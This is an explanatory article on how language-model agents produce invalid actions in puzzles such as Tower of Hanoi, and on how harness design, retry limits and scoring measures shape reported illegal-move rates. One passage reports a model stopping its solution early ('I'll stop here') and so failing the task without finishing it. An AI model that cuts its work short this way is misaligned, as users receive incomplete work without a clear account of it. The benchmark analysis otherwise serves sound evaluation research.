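# How language-model agents respond to invalid actions, and what this shows about their grasp of the rules

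## What an invalid action is: the agent loop and the rules of Tower of Hanoi

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions one after another in a setting such as a board game, a simulated house, or an airline's booking software. The model writes text, and other code looks for an action in the text and tries to carry it out. The model's output counts as an invalid action if it contains no readable action or if the action breaks a rule of the setting.

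A language model may make an illegal move because it does not know the rule, but it can also misread a position, lose track of it over a long game or garble the notation. Chess players who know how a bishop moves still try to slide one through a pawn they have overlooked. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the agent proposed, which check the proposal failed and what the agent could have inferred from the refusal. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a few disks, is small enough for us to work out all three by hand.

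### The agent loop

The model works with two other pieces of software, the environment and the harness. The environment stores the true state (in a puzzle, which disk is on which peg), applies the rules and returns a result for each action. The harness builds the model's prompt, extracts the action from its reply, passes that action to the environment and records the result.

A turn begins when the harness writes a prompt, which normally contains the rules, a description of the current state, some record of earlier turns and a request for the next action. The model replies, often with reasoning before the action. A parser in the harness looks for an action in the required format. If it finds one, the environment checks the action against the rules and either executes it, which changes the state, or rejects it. The harness includes the result in the next prompt.

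Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, write the model's half of this as two short formulas:

r ~ M(φ(x)) and a = ψ(r)

Here x is the information for the current step, φ the template that turns it into a prompt, M the model, r its reply, and ψ the extractor that pulls the action a out of the reply. The sign ~ means that the model draws its reply from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a legal action on one run and an illegal one on the next. In their system a second extractor also takes the next state from the model's reply. In an agent loop the environment supplies it. Write L(s) for the set of legal actions in state s, and T(s, a) for the state that action a produces. Then the environment's half is

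s′ = T(s, a) if a belongs to L(s), and s′ = s if it does not.

L(s) depends on the state, but the model has only a description of the state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) formally distinguish the two, since many sentences can describe the same arrangement of disks. A model can therefore know the right rule but apply it to the wrong position.

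Harnesses also differ in how much history they give the model. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025), the Hanoi agent receives its full move history at every step. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) starts a new conversation for each chess move and leaves out the game so far. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes the usual practice after a failed move within a turn. The harness adds the move and the referee's message to the transcript and asks for another move, so the failed move becomes part of the text that the model continues.

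### Malformed actions, illegal moves and unenforced rules

A malformed action is output that the parser cannot read as an action. An illegal move is a readable action that the rules forbid in the current state. Researchers often count the two together. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as an illegal move if no move can be extracted from it.

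A combined count of unreadable replies and illegal moves can be very misleading. Kolasani and colleagues counted the two separately for 76 models from 2025 and earlier, which played chess through three text commands: one to see the board, one to list the legal moves and one to move. Unreadable replies made up 62.1% of the mistakes and illegal moves 37.9%, so the combined figure would mostly have measured whether models could type a command rather than what they knew about chess.

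The number of replies counted as malformed depends on the parser as much as on the model. The parser in the 2026 chess study accepts a move with extra symbols but rejects an ambiguous one, such as a knight move that fits two knights, even if both readings are legal. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) has a "Bullet" mode that rejects any reply containing visible reasoning, so a model that writes out its reasoning fails on format even if it then names an excellent move.

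Meyerson and colleagues argue, however, that a reply in the wrong format may be a sign that the reasoning behind it also went wrong, and their system discards such replies instead of repairing them. The two counts should be kept separate, but their causes may be related.

The third case is an unenforced rule, which the prompt states but the environment does not check. Suppose the prompt for a Hanoi game adds a rule against moving the same disk twice in a row, but the programmer wrote no test for it. An agent that moves the smallest disk from peg A to peg B and then from B to C has broken the rule, but the environment executes both moves and logs them as successes. By the definition above, the second move is not an invalid action, because the environment carried it out. The agent gets no signal that it broke the rule. Counting rejections will also miss the violation, so someone has to check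 the log against the rule to find it.

A move can be bad without being invalid. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, pushing a crate into a corner can make the level unsolvable, but the rules permit it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* treats such losing moves as a different kind of failure from illegal ones, which is the right division for questions about knowledge of the rules.

### The rules of Tower of Hanoi

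The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on one peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg. The player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The largest disk can move only when the other n − 1 disks are all on a single other peg. Getting them there is itself a Hanoi problem with n − 1 disks. The largest disk then moves once, and the other n − 1 move again, on top of it. If m(n) is the minimum number of moves, then m(n) = 2m(n − 1) + 1, and with m(1) = 1 this gives 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The rules don't require the shortest solution, so an agent can return to earlier positions many times without making an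 invalid move. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose Hanoi tests set off much of the recent work on the puzzle, grades whether each move is valid and whether the stack reaches its destination, and ignores the number of moves.

The disks on any peg can stand in only one order, so choosing a peg for each disk determines the whole arrangement. With three pegs and n disks, there are 3^n states, or 81 in the four-disk version that Song and colleagues use.

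A move can go between six ordered pairs of pegs: A to B, B to A, A to C, C to A, B to C and C to B. Su and colleagues prove, by counting occupied pegs, that three of these moves are legal in every state except those in which all disks share a peg, where only two are. A quicker argument takes the pegs two at a time. If both pegs hold disks, the smaller of the two top disks can move onto the other peg, but the larger cannot move the opposite way. If only one peg holds disks, the only possible move is onto the empty one. Each of these pairs allows exactly one legal move, so three pairs allow three. Both pegs of a pair are empty only when every disk is on the third peg, and that pair then allows no move, which leaves two.

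A player who picks at random among the six ordered pairs of pegs makes an illegal move half the time in most states, and two times in three on the opening move, when all the disks are on one peg. The average over the 81 states of the four-disk puzzle is 50.6%. In chess, random picking would fail more than 99% of the time on White's first move, because the board has 4,032 ordered pairs of distinct squares and only 20 moves are legal. An agent that breaks the rules on half its turns is therefore doing about as well as chance in Hanoi, but far better than chance in chess.

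Two conventions can make the comparison misleading. The "random" player in much of this literature, including the random agent of Su and colleagues, chooses only from the legal moves, so it is a baseline for skill but not for legality. Some studies also count an additional kind of error. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats picking up a disk and putting it back on the same peg as an invalid move. If the agent can name the same peg twice, there are nine possible calls instead of six, and blind guessing produces an invalid move two-thirds of the time.

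### One position worked through

In this example, the disks are numbered from smallest to largest, with disk 3 on peg A, disk 1 on peg B and disk 2 on peg C. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of games for language-model agents, explains the size rule in its manual with a similar position, one disk on each peg. The six proposals have the following results.

| Proposal | What would happen | Status |
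|---|---|---|
| B to A | disk 1 lands on disk 3 | legal |
| B to C | disk 1 lands on disk 2 | legal |
| C to A | disk 2 lands on disk 3 | legal |
| A to B | disk 3 lands on disk 1 | illegal |
| A to C | disk 3 lands on disk 2 | illegal |
| C to B | disk 2 lands on disk 1 | illegal |

Suppose the agent proposes moving a disk from A to B, and the environment rejects the move without giving a reason. Between two pegs that are not both empty, exactly one direction is legal, so the agent can infer that B to A is legal without knowing where the disks are. A successful recovery therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the agent knows the state of the board. In this position, a program that simply reversed every rejected move would always recover, and a player that guessed at random among the other five moves would recover three times in five.

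Proposing A to B again immediately, however, cannot work. The rejection did not move the disks, and a move's legality depends only on their positions, so the environment will refuse A to B again for the same reason.

Repeating A to B immediately is always a mistake, but the same action may be a good move a few turns later, once the position has changed. If the agent next plays B to C, peg B is empty and A to B becomes legal. If it plays B to A, then A to B is also legal, but only moves disk 1 back. If it plays C to A, disk 2 sits on top of peg A while disk 1 is still on B, so A to B remains illegal.

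### What the interface lets an agent get wrong

Su and colleagues give their agent the tool move_disk(from_peg, to_peg), which takes the top disk from the first peg, so the agent cannot move two disks at once or pull one from the middle of a stack. It can still try to put a larger disk on a smaller one, move from an empty peg, or make a call that names the same peg twice or a peg that does not exist. Wu and colleagues also rule out repeated and nonexistent pegs by offering a fixed list of six actions. The written definition of an invalid move can include moves that the interface does not let the agent attempt. Song and colleagues include attempts to move a buried disk, but their agents answer by filling in two rod names in a sentence about "the top disk", so they cannot attempt this.

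*The Illusion of Thinking* uses a longer notation, in which each move names the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Its simulator checks four things: that the pegs exist, that the source peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it will not land on a smaller one. The third check is needed only because the agent names the disk. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) disguises the puzzle as numbers in lists. It likewise has separate rules for whether a number is at the end of its list and whether its size allows the move.

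Requiring the agent to name the disk exposes some errors that a two-peg call hides. For example, an agent might start with three disks on peg A, wrongly record disk 1 as already on C, and try to move disk 2 to B. With a two-peg call, it writes "A to B", the environment moves disk 1, and the log shows a legal move. If it has to name the disk, it writes "disk 2, A to B", and the environment rejects the move because disk 2 is not on top. Trying to take a disk from a peg it isn't on is even more informative, because it suggests that the agent has the position wrong rather than that it doesn't know the size rule.

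The longer notation also raises the share of random guesses that are illegal. With three disks there are 18 combinations of disk and ordered peg pair, and only three are legal in the worked position, so a random guess fails five times in six. With ten disks it fails 95% of the time in most states. An illegal rate of 45% would therefore be barely better than guessing for an agent that names only two pegs, but far better than guessing for one that must also name the disk.

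## How environments answer an illegal move, and how the response is scored

An agent's rate of illegal moves also depends on what the environment does after rejecting a move. An agent that misjudges one position can make four illegal proposals if the environment allows three more tries, but only one if the first illegal move loses the game. The environment's reply also determines how much the agent could have learned before it moved again, which affects how harshly we should judge a repeated mistake.

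### Seven replies

Most of the examples here come from four 2026 papers. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a personal assistant's errands, such as answering email or booking a flight, using simulated services and a command line. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models puzzles in the form of pictures. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three older text environments: ALFWorld (a simulated house), WebShop (an imitation online shop) and TextCraft (a Minecraft-style crafting game).

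The table lists seven replies, which environments often combine.

| Reply to an illegal move | Example | What an evaluator can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a reason | The command line in Long and colleagues, which can name a missing file | Whether the agent can use an explanation | Whether it knew the rule before reading the explanation |
| Bare "invalid, try again" | Chess in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Whether the agent can find a legal move unaided | Whether it found the fault or just tried something else |
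| Silent no-op | The picture puzzles of Ge and colleagues | Whether the agent reacts to an unchanged board | Whether a repeat comes from ignorance of the rule or from not noticing the failure |
| Lost step | WebShop in Wen and colleagues, with 15 steps per task | What wasted steps cost in unfinished tasks | Whether a given task failed through illegal moves or a poor plan, if only success is scored |
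| Default action | Poker in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues: a check or fold after two illegal actions in a row | How the agent plays later turns | What legal action the agent would have chosen |
| Return to the last valid state | A Hanoi plan of several moves, worked through below | How much of the plan was legal | Whether the rest of the plan would have worked |
| Loss after a fixed number of attempts | Chess in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues: the fourth invalid reply loses | Whether the agent can finish a game | Everything after the loss |

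The evaluator's log can hold much more than what the environment tells the agent. Ge and colleagues record each rejection and the reason for it, but the model receives only the unchanged picture. In WebShop, Wen and colleagues reply "Invalid action!" to every refused operation and keep the specific reason in the log. The evaluator can therefore still know which rule the agent broke when the reply is terse, but the agent has less opportunity to correct itself. An agent that repeats a move after reading "disk 3 is larger than disk 1" has ignored an explanation, whereas one that repeats a move after a silent no-op may not know that the first attempt failed.

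Under a silent no-op, the harness alone can cause the repetition. Ge and colleagues run their models at temperature 0, so the model always picks its most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. If a harness with that setting also left the previous turn out of the prompt, the model would get exactly the same input after an illegal move and should give the same answer until the steps ran out. The log would then show a long run of exact repeats from a model that never had any evidence that its move had been refused.

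ALFWorld answers an invalid action with "Nothing happens.", which falls between a bare rejection and a silent no-op. The reply marks the failure, but it reads like narration, and an agent could think the action worked and had no visible effect.

Whether a step lost to an illegal action affects the success rate depends on how many steps the agent can spare. In Swap, a puzzle from Ge and colleagues, the agent rearranges lettered blocks by exchanging one at a time with an empty cell. On the easier boards, the step limit is 1.2 times the length of the shortest solution, rounded up. If the shortest solution takes 11 moves, the limit is 14, so the agent can still finish after three illegal actions but not after four. In ALFWorld, where Wen and colleagues allow 50 steps, three wasted actions would often not change the outcome.

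Default actions cause a different problem, because part of the score then reflects the harness's action instead of the model's. If a poker harness replaces an illegal bet with a fold, the chip count includes the result as if the model had chosen to fold. The fold can lose the model a hand it would have won, or save it money on a hand it would have lost.

Returning to the last valid state differs from an ordinary rejection only when the agent submits several moves at once. Suppose three disks stand on peg A and the agent sends the plan A to C, A to B, A to B, C to B. The first two moves are legal and leave disk 1 on C, disk 2 on B and disk 3 on A. The third is illegal because it would put disk 3 on the smaller disk 2. An environment that keeps the legal part of the plan returns the position after the second move. An environment that accepts or refuses the plan as a whole puts all three disks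 back on A. An environment could also skip the illegal move and play the last one, which would leave disk 1 on top of disk 2 on peg B. An agent that assumes the wrong convention will plan its next moves from the wrong position, even if it knows every rule of the puzzle.

### A ten-turn episode and its scores

In this invented example, an agent is partway through a Tower of Hanoi game. It names two pegs per move, and the environment rejects illegal moves without explaining why. The agent has at most four attempts per turn, and the game ends if all four fail.

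The agent's first proposal is legal on turns 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. On turn 3, its first proposal is illegal and its second is legal. On turn 7, it proposes the same illegal move three times and then a legal one. On turn 10, it proposes the same illegal move four times and loses. The illegal move is different on each of these three turns. In total, the agent makes 7 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 17 proposals, of which 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 are illegal.

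T is the number of turns, N the number of proposals, m the number of malformed proposals, i the number of illegal proposals, and f the number of turns whose first readable proposal is illegal. Here T = 10, N = 17, m = 0, i = 8 and f = 3.

| Measure | Formula | This episode |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt illegal rate | f / T | 3/10 = 30% |
| Illegal rate per proposal | i / (N − m) | 8/17 = 47% |
| Invalid-action rate | (i + m) / N | 8/17 = 47% |
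| Recovery at the next attempt | those of the f turns on which the next proposal is legal / f | 1/3 |
| Eventual recovery | those of the f turns that end in a legal move / f | 2/3 |
| Exact repeat rate | illegal proposals identical to an earlier rejected one / i | 5/8 |
| Repeat rate after normalising | the same count, with every call in one standard form / i | 5/8 |
| Loop rate | executed moves that lead back to an earlier state / all executed moves | 0/9 if no position recurs |
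| Error token density | tokens in failed actions and their error messages / all tokens in the episode | 47% if all actions and replies are equally long |

The first-attempt rate measures how often the agent picks an illegal move when it faces a new position, while the per-proposal rate also reflects how the agent handles rejection. In this episode, 3 of the 10 first attempts and 5 of the 7 retries are illegal. The per-proposal rate of 47% is a weighted average of the two, so it moves towards the retry rate as the number of retries grows. The first-attempt rate is therefore the better starting point for judging how well the agent knows the rules.

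The exact repeat rate of five in eight is the highest this episode could produce. Three of the eight were the first illegal proposal of a turn and had nothing to repeat, since the three moves differ. The other five were retries, and all of them were repeats. Dividing by the total number of retries gives 5/7, or 71%, which describes the agent's habit better. All five repeats came while the position was unchanged. An evaluator should count repeats separately if the position has changed in between.

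Normalising matters when the agent can write one action in several ways. Suppose that on turn 7 the agent wrote "A to B", then "a to b", then "A → B". Comparing the raw strings finds no repeats on that turn, so the exact repeat rate falls to 3/8. Converting the actions to a standard form first brings it back to 5/8. The standard form should keep everything that affects the result. If it dropped the destination peg, for example, "A to B" and "A to C" would look like the same failure.

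The loop rate excludes rejected moves. A rejected move leaves the disks where they were, so every illegal move would otherwise count as a loop.

Error token density depends on the length of the environment's replies. If each action and each reply takes 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the 8 failed actions and their replies take up 320 of the episode's 680 tokens, or 47%. If the replies to illegal moves are 100 tokens long, the share rises to 960 of 1,320 tokens, or 73%, even though the agent plays the same way. Including the opening instructions in the total would lower both percentages.

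### Measures for agents with many tools

An assistant that works with email, files and a command line has no short list of legal moves, so an evaluator has to infer failure from the replies. Long and colleagues analyse the logs of 17 models, each of which attempted 134 tasks three times. They treat a call as failed if the reply contains a word from the standard vocabulary of errors. Then they look at the next call and ask whether the agent repeated the failed call, changed its arguments, switched to another tool or gave up. Their recovery quality is

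recovery quality = (retries with changed arguments + switches of tool) / errors.

In the ten-turn episode, the agent changes its action after two of the eight refusals, on turns 3 and 7, so its recovery quality is 25%. This is below both recovery rates in the table because the measure counts each repeat as a separate failure to adapt. The score can also be far too high, because the formula counts any change of action, even if the new call fails too. An agent that answers each refusal with a different illegal move can score nearly 100% without ever recovering.

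They also define two measures of repetition:

loop intensity = longest run of calls to the same tool / all calls

redundancy rate = 1 − (distinct calls / all calls)

For the redundancy rate, two calls count as the same if they use the same tool with the same arguments, even if the arguments are in a different order. Loop intensity ignores arguments, so reading ten different files in a row counts as a run of ten.

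These measures suit office tasks, where an agent usually has reason to vary its calls, but in a small game they don't show whether the agent is stuck. A Tower of Hanoi agent has one tool, so its loop intensity is always 1. It has only six different calls to choose from, and a perfect ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, so even a perfect solution has a redundancy rate of at least 99.4%.

Long and colleagues describe the number of errors per call as a lower bound, because a keyword search misses calls that do the wrong thing without reporting an error. It would probably also miss ALFWorld's "Nothing happens.", which contains no ordinary error word. The search can also overcount, since a successful call that searches a log file may return the word "error" many times.

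Two more measures concern failures that produce no message. The verification rate is the share of writes, such as a saved file or an updated record, that the agent follows with a read or a test within its next three steps. The blind-edit rate is the share of writes that go to files the agent had not read. An agent that never looks at the result of a write cannot detect a silent no-op.

Across the 17 models, loop intensity has the strongest correlation with average task score (−0.58), followed by blind-edit rate (−0.37), recovery quality (+0.36) and verification rate (+0.35). Only the correlation for loops is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value beyond about ±0.48 with so few models. It doesn't show that loops cause low scores, because weaker models may loop more and also fail more for other reasons.

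### Keeping illegal actions apart from other failures

The harness of Ge and colleagues records API failures, invalid responses and illegal actions separately. If the connection to a model's provider fails, the harness records an API failure and sends nothing to the environment. If a reply arrives without a readable action, the harness records an invalid response and passes a placeholder to the environment.

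There are five interactive puzzles, with 300 episodes each:

- In Untangle, the agent moves the ends of ropes between holes in a board until no ropes cross. It may not pick an empty hole as the source or an occupied one as the target.
- In Pipe, it rotates pieces of pipe to connect a network. It may not choose an empty cell.
- In One Stroke, it draws a line that separates coloured regions. The line may not leave the board, reuse an edge or close a loop, though the agent may undo the last step by moving straight back.
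- In Swap, it may exchange any block with the empty cell on the easier boards, but on the harder ones only a block in the same row or column.
- In Chat Noir, it fences in a moving cat by blocking cells. It may not block the cat's own cell or one that is already blocked.

Ge and colleagues sampled 35 failures from each of five puzzles for two models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and InternVL3.5-241B, and labelled each failure with one cause. The label closest to an illegal move is "dynamic violation", meaning the model assumed a step the puzzle forbids, such as a path through a blocked cell. Gemini-3.1-Pro had one such failure in 175, and InternVL3.5-241B had 51, of which 27 were in One Stroke and 24 in Chat Noir.

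These are shares of failed episodes, not rates of illegal actions, so an episode with one forbidden step counts the same as an episode with ten. Each failure got the first label in a fixed order that explained it, and misunderstanding the task and misreading the picture both came before dynamic violations. An illegal action that followed from a misread board was therefore labelled a perception failure. If the labels are right, the 51 cases are better evidence of how well agents grasp the rules than a raw count of rejections would be, because they exclude failures that a misread board could explain.

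Swap shows the opposite problem, where a model can have a rule wrong without making illegal moves as a result. On the easier boards, both models played as if only a block next to the gap could move, as in an ordinary sliding puzzle, although the real rule lets any block move. Ge and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the Swap failures to misunderstanding the task, mostly this mistake. Every move that obeys the stricter, imagined rule also obeys the real one, so the environment doesn't reject any of these moves. A low illegal rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the rules right, since it may only show that the agent's version of the rules is no looser than the real one.

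Scoring only the final position can hide illegal moves. In a separate test, Ge and colleagues asked six video generators to produce videos of three of the puzzles being solved. No environment checked the changes between frames, so a pipe could change shape or one rope could pass through another. The highest share of videos ending in a solved position, for any generator on any puzzle, was 35.2%, but none of the 1,890 videos passed every check on the steps in between. A single bad transition was enough to fail a video, but a human reviewer agreed with the program's verdicts on all 180 videos audited.

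### How the same play can produce different rates

This example reuses the ten-turn episode with different limits on the number of attempts. The agent's choices stay the same, and with a limit of eight it keeps repeating its last illegal move.

| Attempts per turn | Turns played | Illegal per proposal | First-attempt illegal rate | Eventual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% | none possible |
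| 2 | 7 | 3/9 = 33% | 2/7 = 29% | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10 | 8/17 = 47% | 3/10 = 30% | 2/3 |
| 8 | 10 | 12/21 = 57% | 3/10 = 30% | 2/3 |

The per-proposal rate rises from 33% to 57% although the agent is no worse at the puzzle, and the first-attempt rate hardly changes. Two studies that report illegal moves per proposal are comparable only if they allow the same number of retries. Even then, an agent that repeats rejected moves will appear to know the rules less well than one that makes as many initial errors but then tries a different move.

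A low limit on attempts also removes evidence. With one attempt per turn, the log stops at turn 3, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected its illegal move or repeated it. The score also depends on when a difficult position comes up. If the agent had met the position that ended its game on turn 3 instead of turn 10, it would have made two legal moves and four illegal ones, for a per-proposal illegal rate of 67%. In a large sample of games, models that fail early contribute few late turns, so the late positions mostly come from models that lasted longer. One remedy is to report the illegal rate for each turn number, along with the number of games that reached that turn. Another is to have the harness play a legal move and continue the game, as in poker, and leave that move out of the agent's record.

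Format errors distort these rates in a similar way. Suppose the agent's first reply on turn 3 had named only one peg. That reply would be malformed, so the first readable proposal of the turn would be the legal one that followed. The first-attempt illegal rate would drop to 20%, while the invalid-action rate would stay at 47%. Wen and colleagues use a combined rate of this kind, counting an action as invalid if the environment refuses it or fails to recognise it. In TextCraft, this includes badly written commands. The combined rate is a sensible measure of wasted steps, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent understands the rules. In Untangle, all 35 sampled failures of InternVL3.5-241B were replies that broke off before giving an answer. Counting these as illegal actions would have made the model seem not to understand how to move a rope.

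The chance baseline differs greatly between Hanoi and chess, and it can also change within a single puzzle. On an easier Swap board, with 16 cells and one gap, a player who picks cells at random makes an illegal choice 6% of the time. On a harder board, with 25 cells and the row-or-column rule, only 8 cells are legal, so the random player makes an illegal choice 68% of the time. In Untangle with six ropes on a 36-hole board, a random pair of holes is illegal at least 77% of the time. The random players used by Ge and colleagues and by Su and colleagues make only legal moves, so they don't provide this baseline.

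The agent's per-proposal rate of 47% in the ten-turn episode suggests guessing, since random choice gives 50% in most Hanoi positions. Its first-attempt rate is lower, at 30%, but ten turns are too few to rule out guessing. With a 50% chance of an illegal first attempt on each turn, an agent would make three or fewer in ten turns about 17% of the time.

Recovery rates also need a baseline. In any position where the disks occupy more than one peg, three of the six moves are illegal. A player who picks at random, with no memory of the refusal, therefore recovers at the next attempt half the time and within three further attempts 87.5% of the time. The agent recovered one time in three at the next attempt and two times in three within three. An eventual recovery rate of 90% for a Hanoi agent would be about what random guessing achieves. A random player who avoids rejected moves does better,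 because four different proposals must include a legal one. With four attempts allowed, an agent can fail a turn from such a position only by repeating a rejected move or by writing something unreadable.

An agent with a lower invalid-action rate does not always finish more tasks. Wen and colleagues tested versions of an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The basic version had an invalid-action rate of 16.7% and finished 76.9% of the tasks. When they added guidance drawn from earlier successful runs, the invalid-action rate rose to 26.3%, but the agent finished 85.8% of the tasks, 12 more than the basic version. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, a version with a 4.7% invalid-action rate finished one task fewer than a version with an 11% rate.

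Both versions in the smaller test used a legality checker, code outside the model that tests a proposed action before it is played. The agent could revise a blocked action up to five times, and only the action it finally submitted reached ALFWorld. The invalid-action rate is based on ALFWorld's replies, so it excludes blocked proposals. The 11% therefore measures the model and the checker together, and the model may have proposed invalid actions far more often.

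## Tower of Hanoi: illegal moves in whole solutions and in step-by-step play

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off a public argument about whether language models can reason. Much of it concerned Tower of Hanoi. The models solved the puzzle with a few disks, but most failed almost every time once there were eight or nine. A model could have failed because it didn't know the rules, because it made one slip in a long list of correct moves, or because it stopped writing halfway. Later experiments on the same puzzle help separate these causes.

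### Whole solutions written in one go

The Apple team asked each model for a complete list of moves, without feedback along the way. A simulator checked the list move by move from the starting position. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without extended reasoning before the answer, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. They filtered out replies in the wrong format, so malformed answers shouldn't explain the failures.

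The team used the same simulator to check the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted while reasoning. With up to four disks, its early drafts were correct more often than its later ones, because it found a solution and then kept trying others. With five to seven disks, the later drafts were slightly better. With eight or more, hardly any drafts were correct. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they were mostly well below their token limit.

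When a model writes out all its moves at once, the list contains little usable evidence about legality. Nothing rejects the first illegal move, so the model continues as if it had worked, and its later moves start from a position that doesn't exist on the board. The only useful measurement from each solution is therefore how far the model gets before its first illegal move.

Even that number can be misleading, because the first illegal move is not always the first mistake. The shortest solution for three disks begins with disk 1 from A to C, disk 2 from A to B, disk 1 from C to B and disk 3 from A to C. Suppose a model writes "disk 1, C to A" as its third move and then continues with the standard solution. This mistake is legal, because disk 1 can go on top of disk 3. The simulator stops at the fourth move because disk 1 is now on top of disk 3, even though that move is the correct fourth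 move in the standard solution. If the model had named only the pegs, the simulator would have moved disk 1 on the fourth move and disk 2 on the fifth, then stopped at the sixth, which tries to take a disk from an empty peg.

The format in *LEAD* (2026) makes such cases easier to diagnose, because the model has to write the resulting position after every move. In the example, a model that moves disk 1 to A but records it on B has lost track of the position, whereas one that records it on A and then moves disk 3 from under it has broken the top-disk rule despite recording the position correctly.

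### The objection about output length

In a reply that went viral the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests and pointed out that some of the Apple team's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the team counted these cases as failures. The objection is right, but it doesn't apply to Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks.

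Lawsen's other main objection is that long Hanoi solutions take many tokens, so a model might fail because it runs out of room. The first version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the growing list of moves at every step, which would have used up the 64,000-token limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that the models don't do this. Lawsen's revised estimate is 10 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits well within the limit. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) allows 12 tokens per move, or 3,060 tokens for eight disks, excluding reasoning. Su and colleagues repeated the whole-solution test for up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no reply reached it.

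Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they reached the token limit, but argues that they cut their answers short. In a replication that a Twitter user posted, a model ended its answer with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An answer like this fails the test without containing an illegal move, so a low score on whole solutions can overstate how often models break the rules. One example doesn't show how often this happened in the Apple experiments, though the drop in reasoning near the point of failure is consistent with models stopping early.

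Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves. They wrote Lua functions with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. This is decent evidence that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, but weaker evidence that they could judge whether a move is legal. The usual recursive program produces a legal sequence without checking the position of the disks, and a model can reproduce that program from a textbook. Lawsen later called the whole reply a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, but its token arithmetic is easy to check.

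Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the previous moves had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. No single reply had to be long, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They concluded that output length was not the main problem and that the puzzle itself was too complex for the model.

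The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half doesn't follow, because splitting a solution into stages shortens each reply without changing the total number of moves the model has to get right.

### Small error rates over many moves

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes the shortest solution for n disks with probability p^(2^n − 1). The table gives this probability for three error rates.

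| Errors per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model gets an average of one move in 100 wrong, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. The model is equally accurate on each move in both cases, although the fall looks like a sudden loss of ability on a graph. Success falls because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and with it the opportunities for a mistake.

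Newer models show similar drops. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, one of them Tower of Hanoi. Across the nine puzzles, accuracy was high at small sizes and then fell abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. The models broke rules, lost track of the position and gave wrong answers confidently. Stronger models have since replaced these six, so the sizes at which the six failed are a poor guide to what current models can do. The arithmetic in the table applies to any model that makes errors and doesn't correct them.

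Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for Hanoi, but they propose that the performance of a model that reasons algorithmically would decline gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Their formula undermines this test, because it implies that a model that follows the right algorithm but makes an error once in 100 moves would also collapse within a few disks.

But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. A Hanoi solution takes 127 moves with seven disks and 255 with eight. So the model must have made fewer errors per move in River Crossing than the 1% that would explain its Hanoi failures. In the staged Hanoi test, it also used more tokens per stage as disks were added, up to the point where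 it began to fail, which suggests that the stages were getting harder.

### One disk per tool call

An environment that refuses illegal moves should remove much of the problem, because an illegal proposal no longer ruins the solution and the agent can undo any legal move. In the eight-disk puzzle, the goal is at most 255 moves from any position, so an agent can always recover from a mistake.

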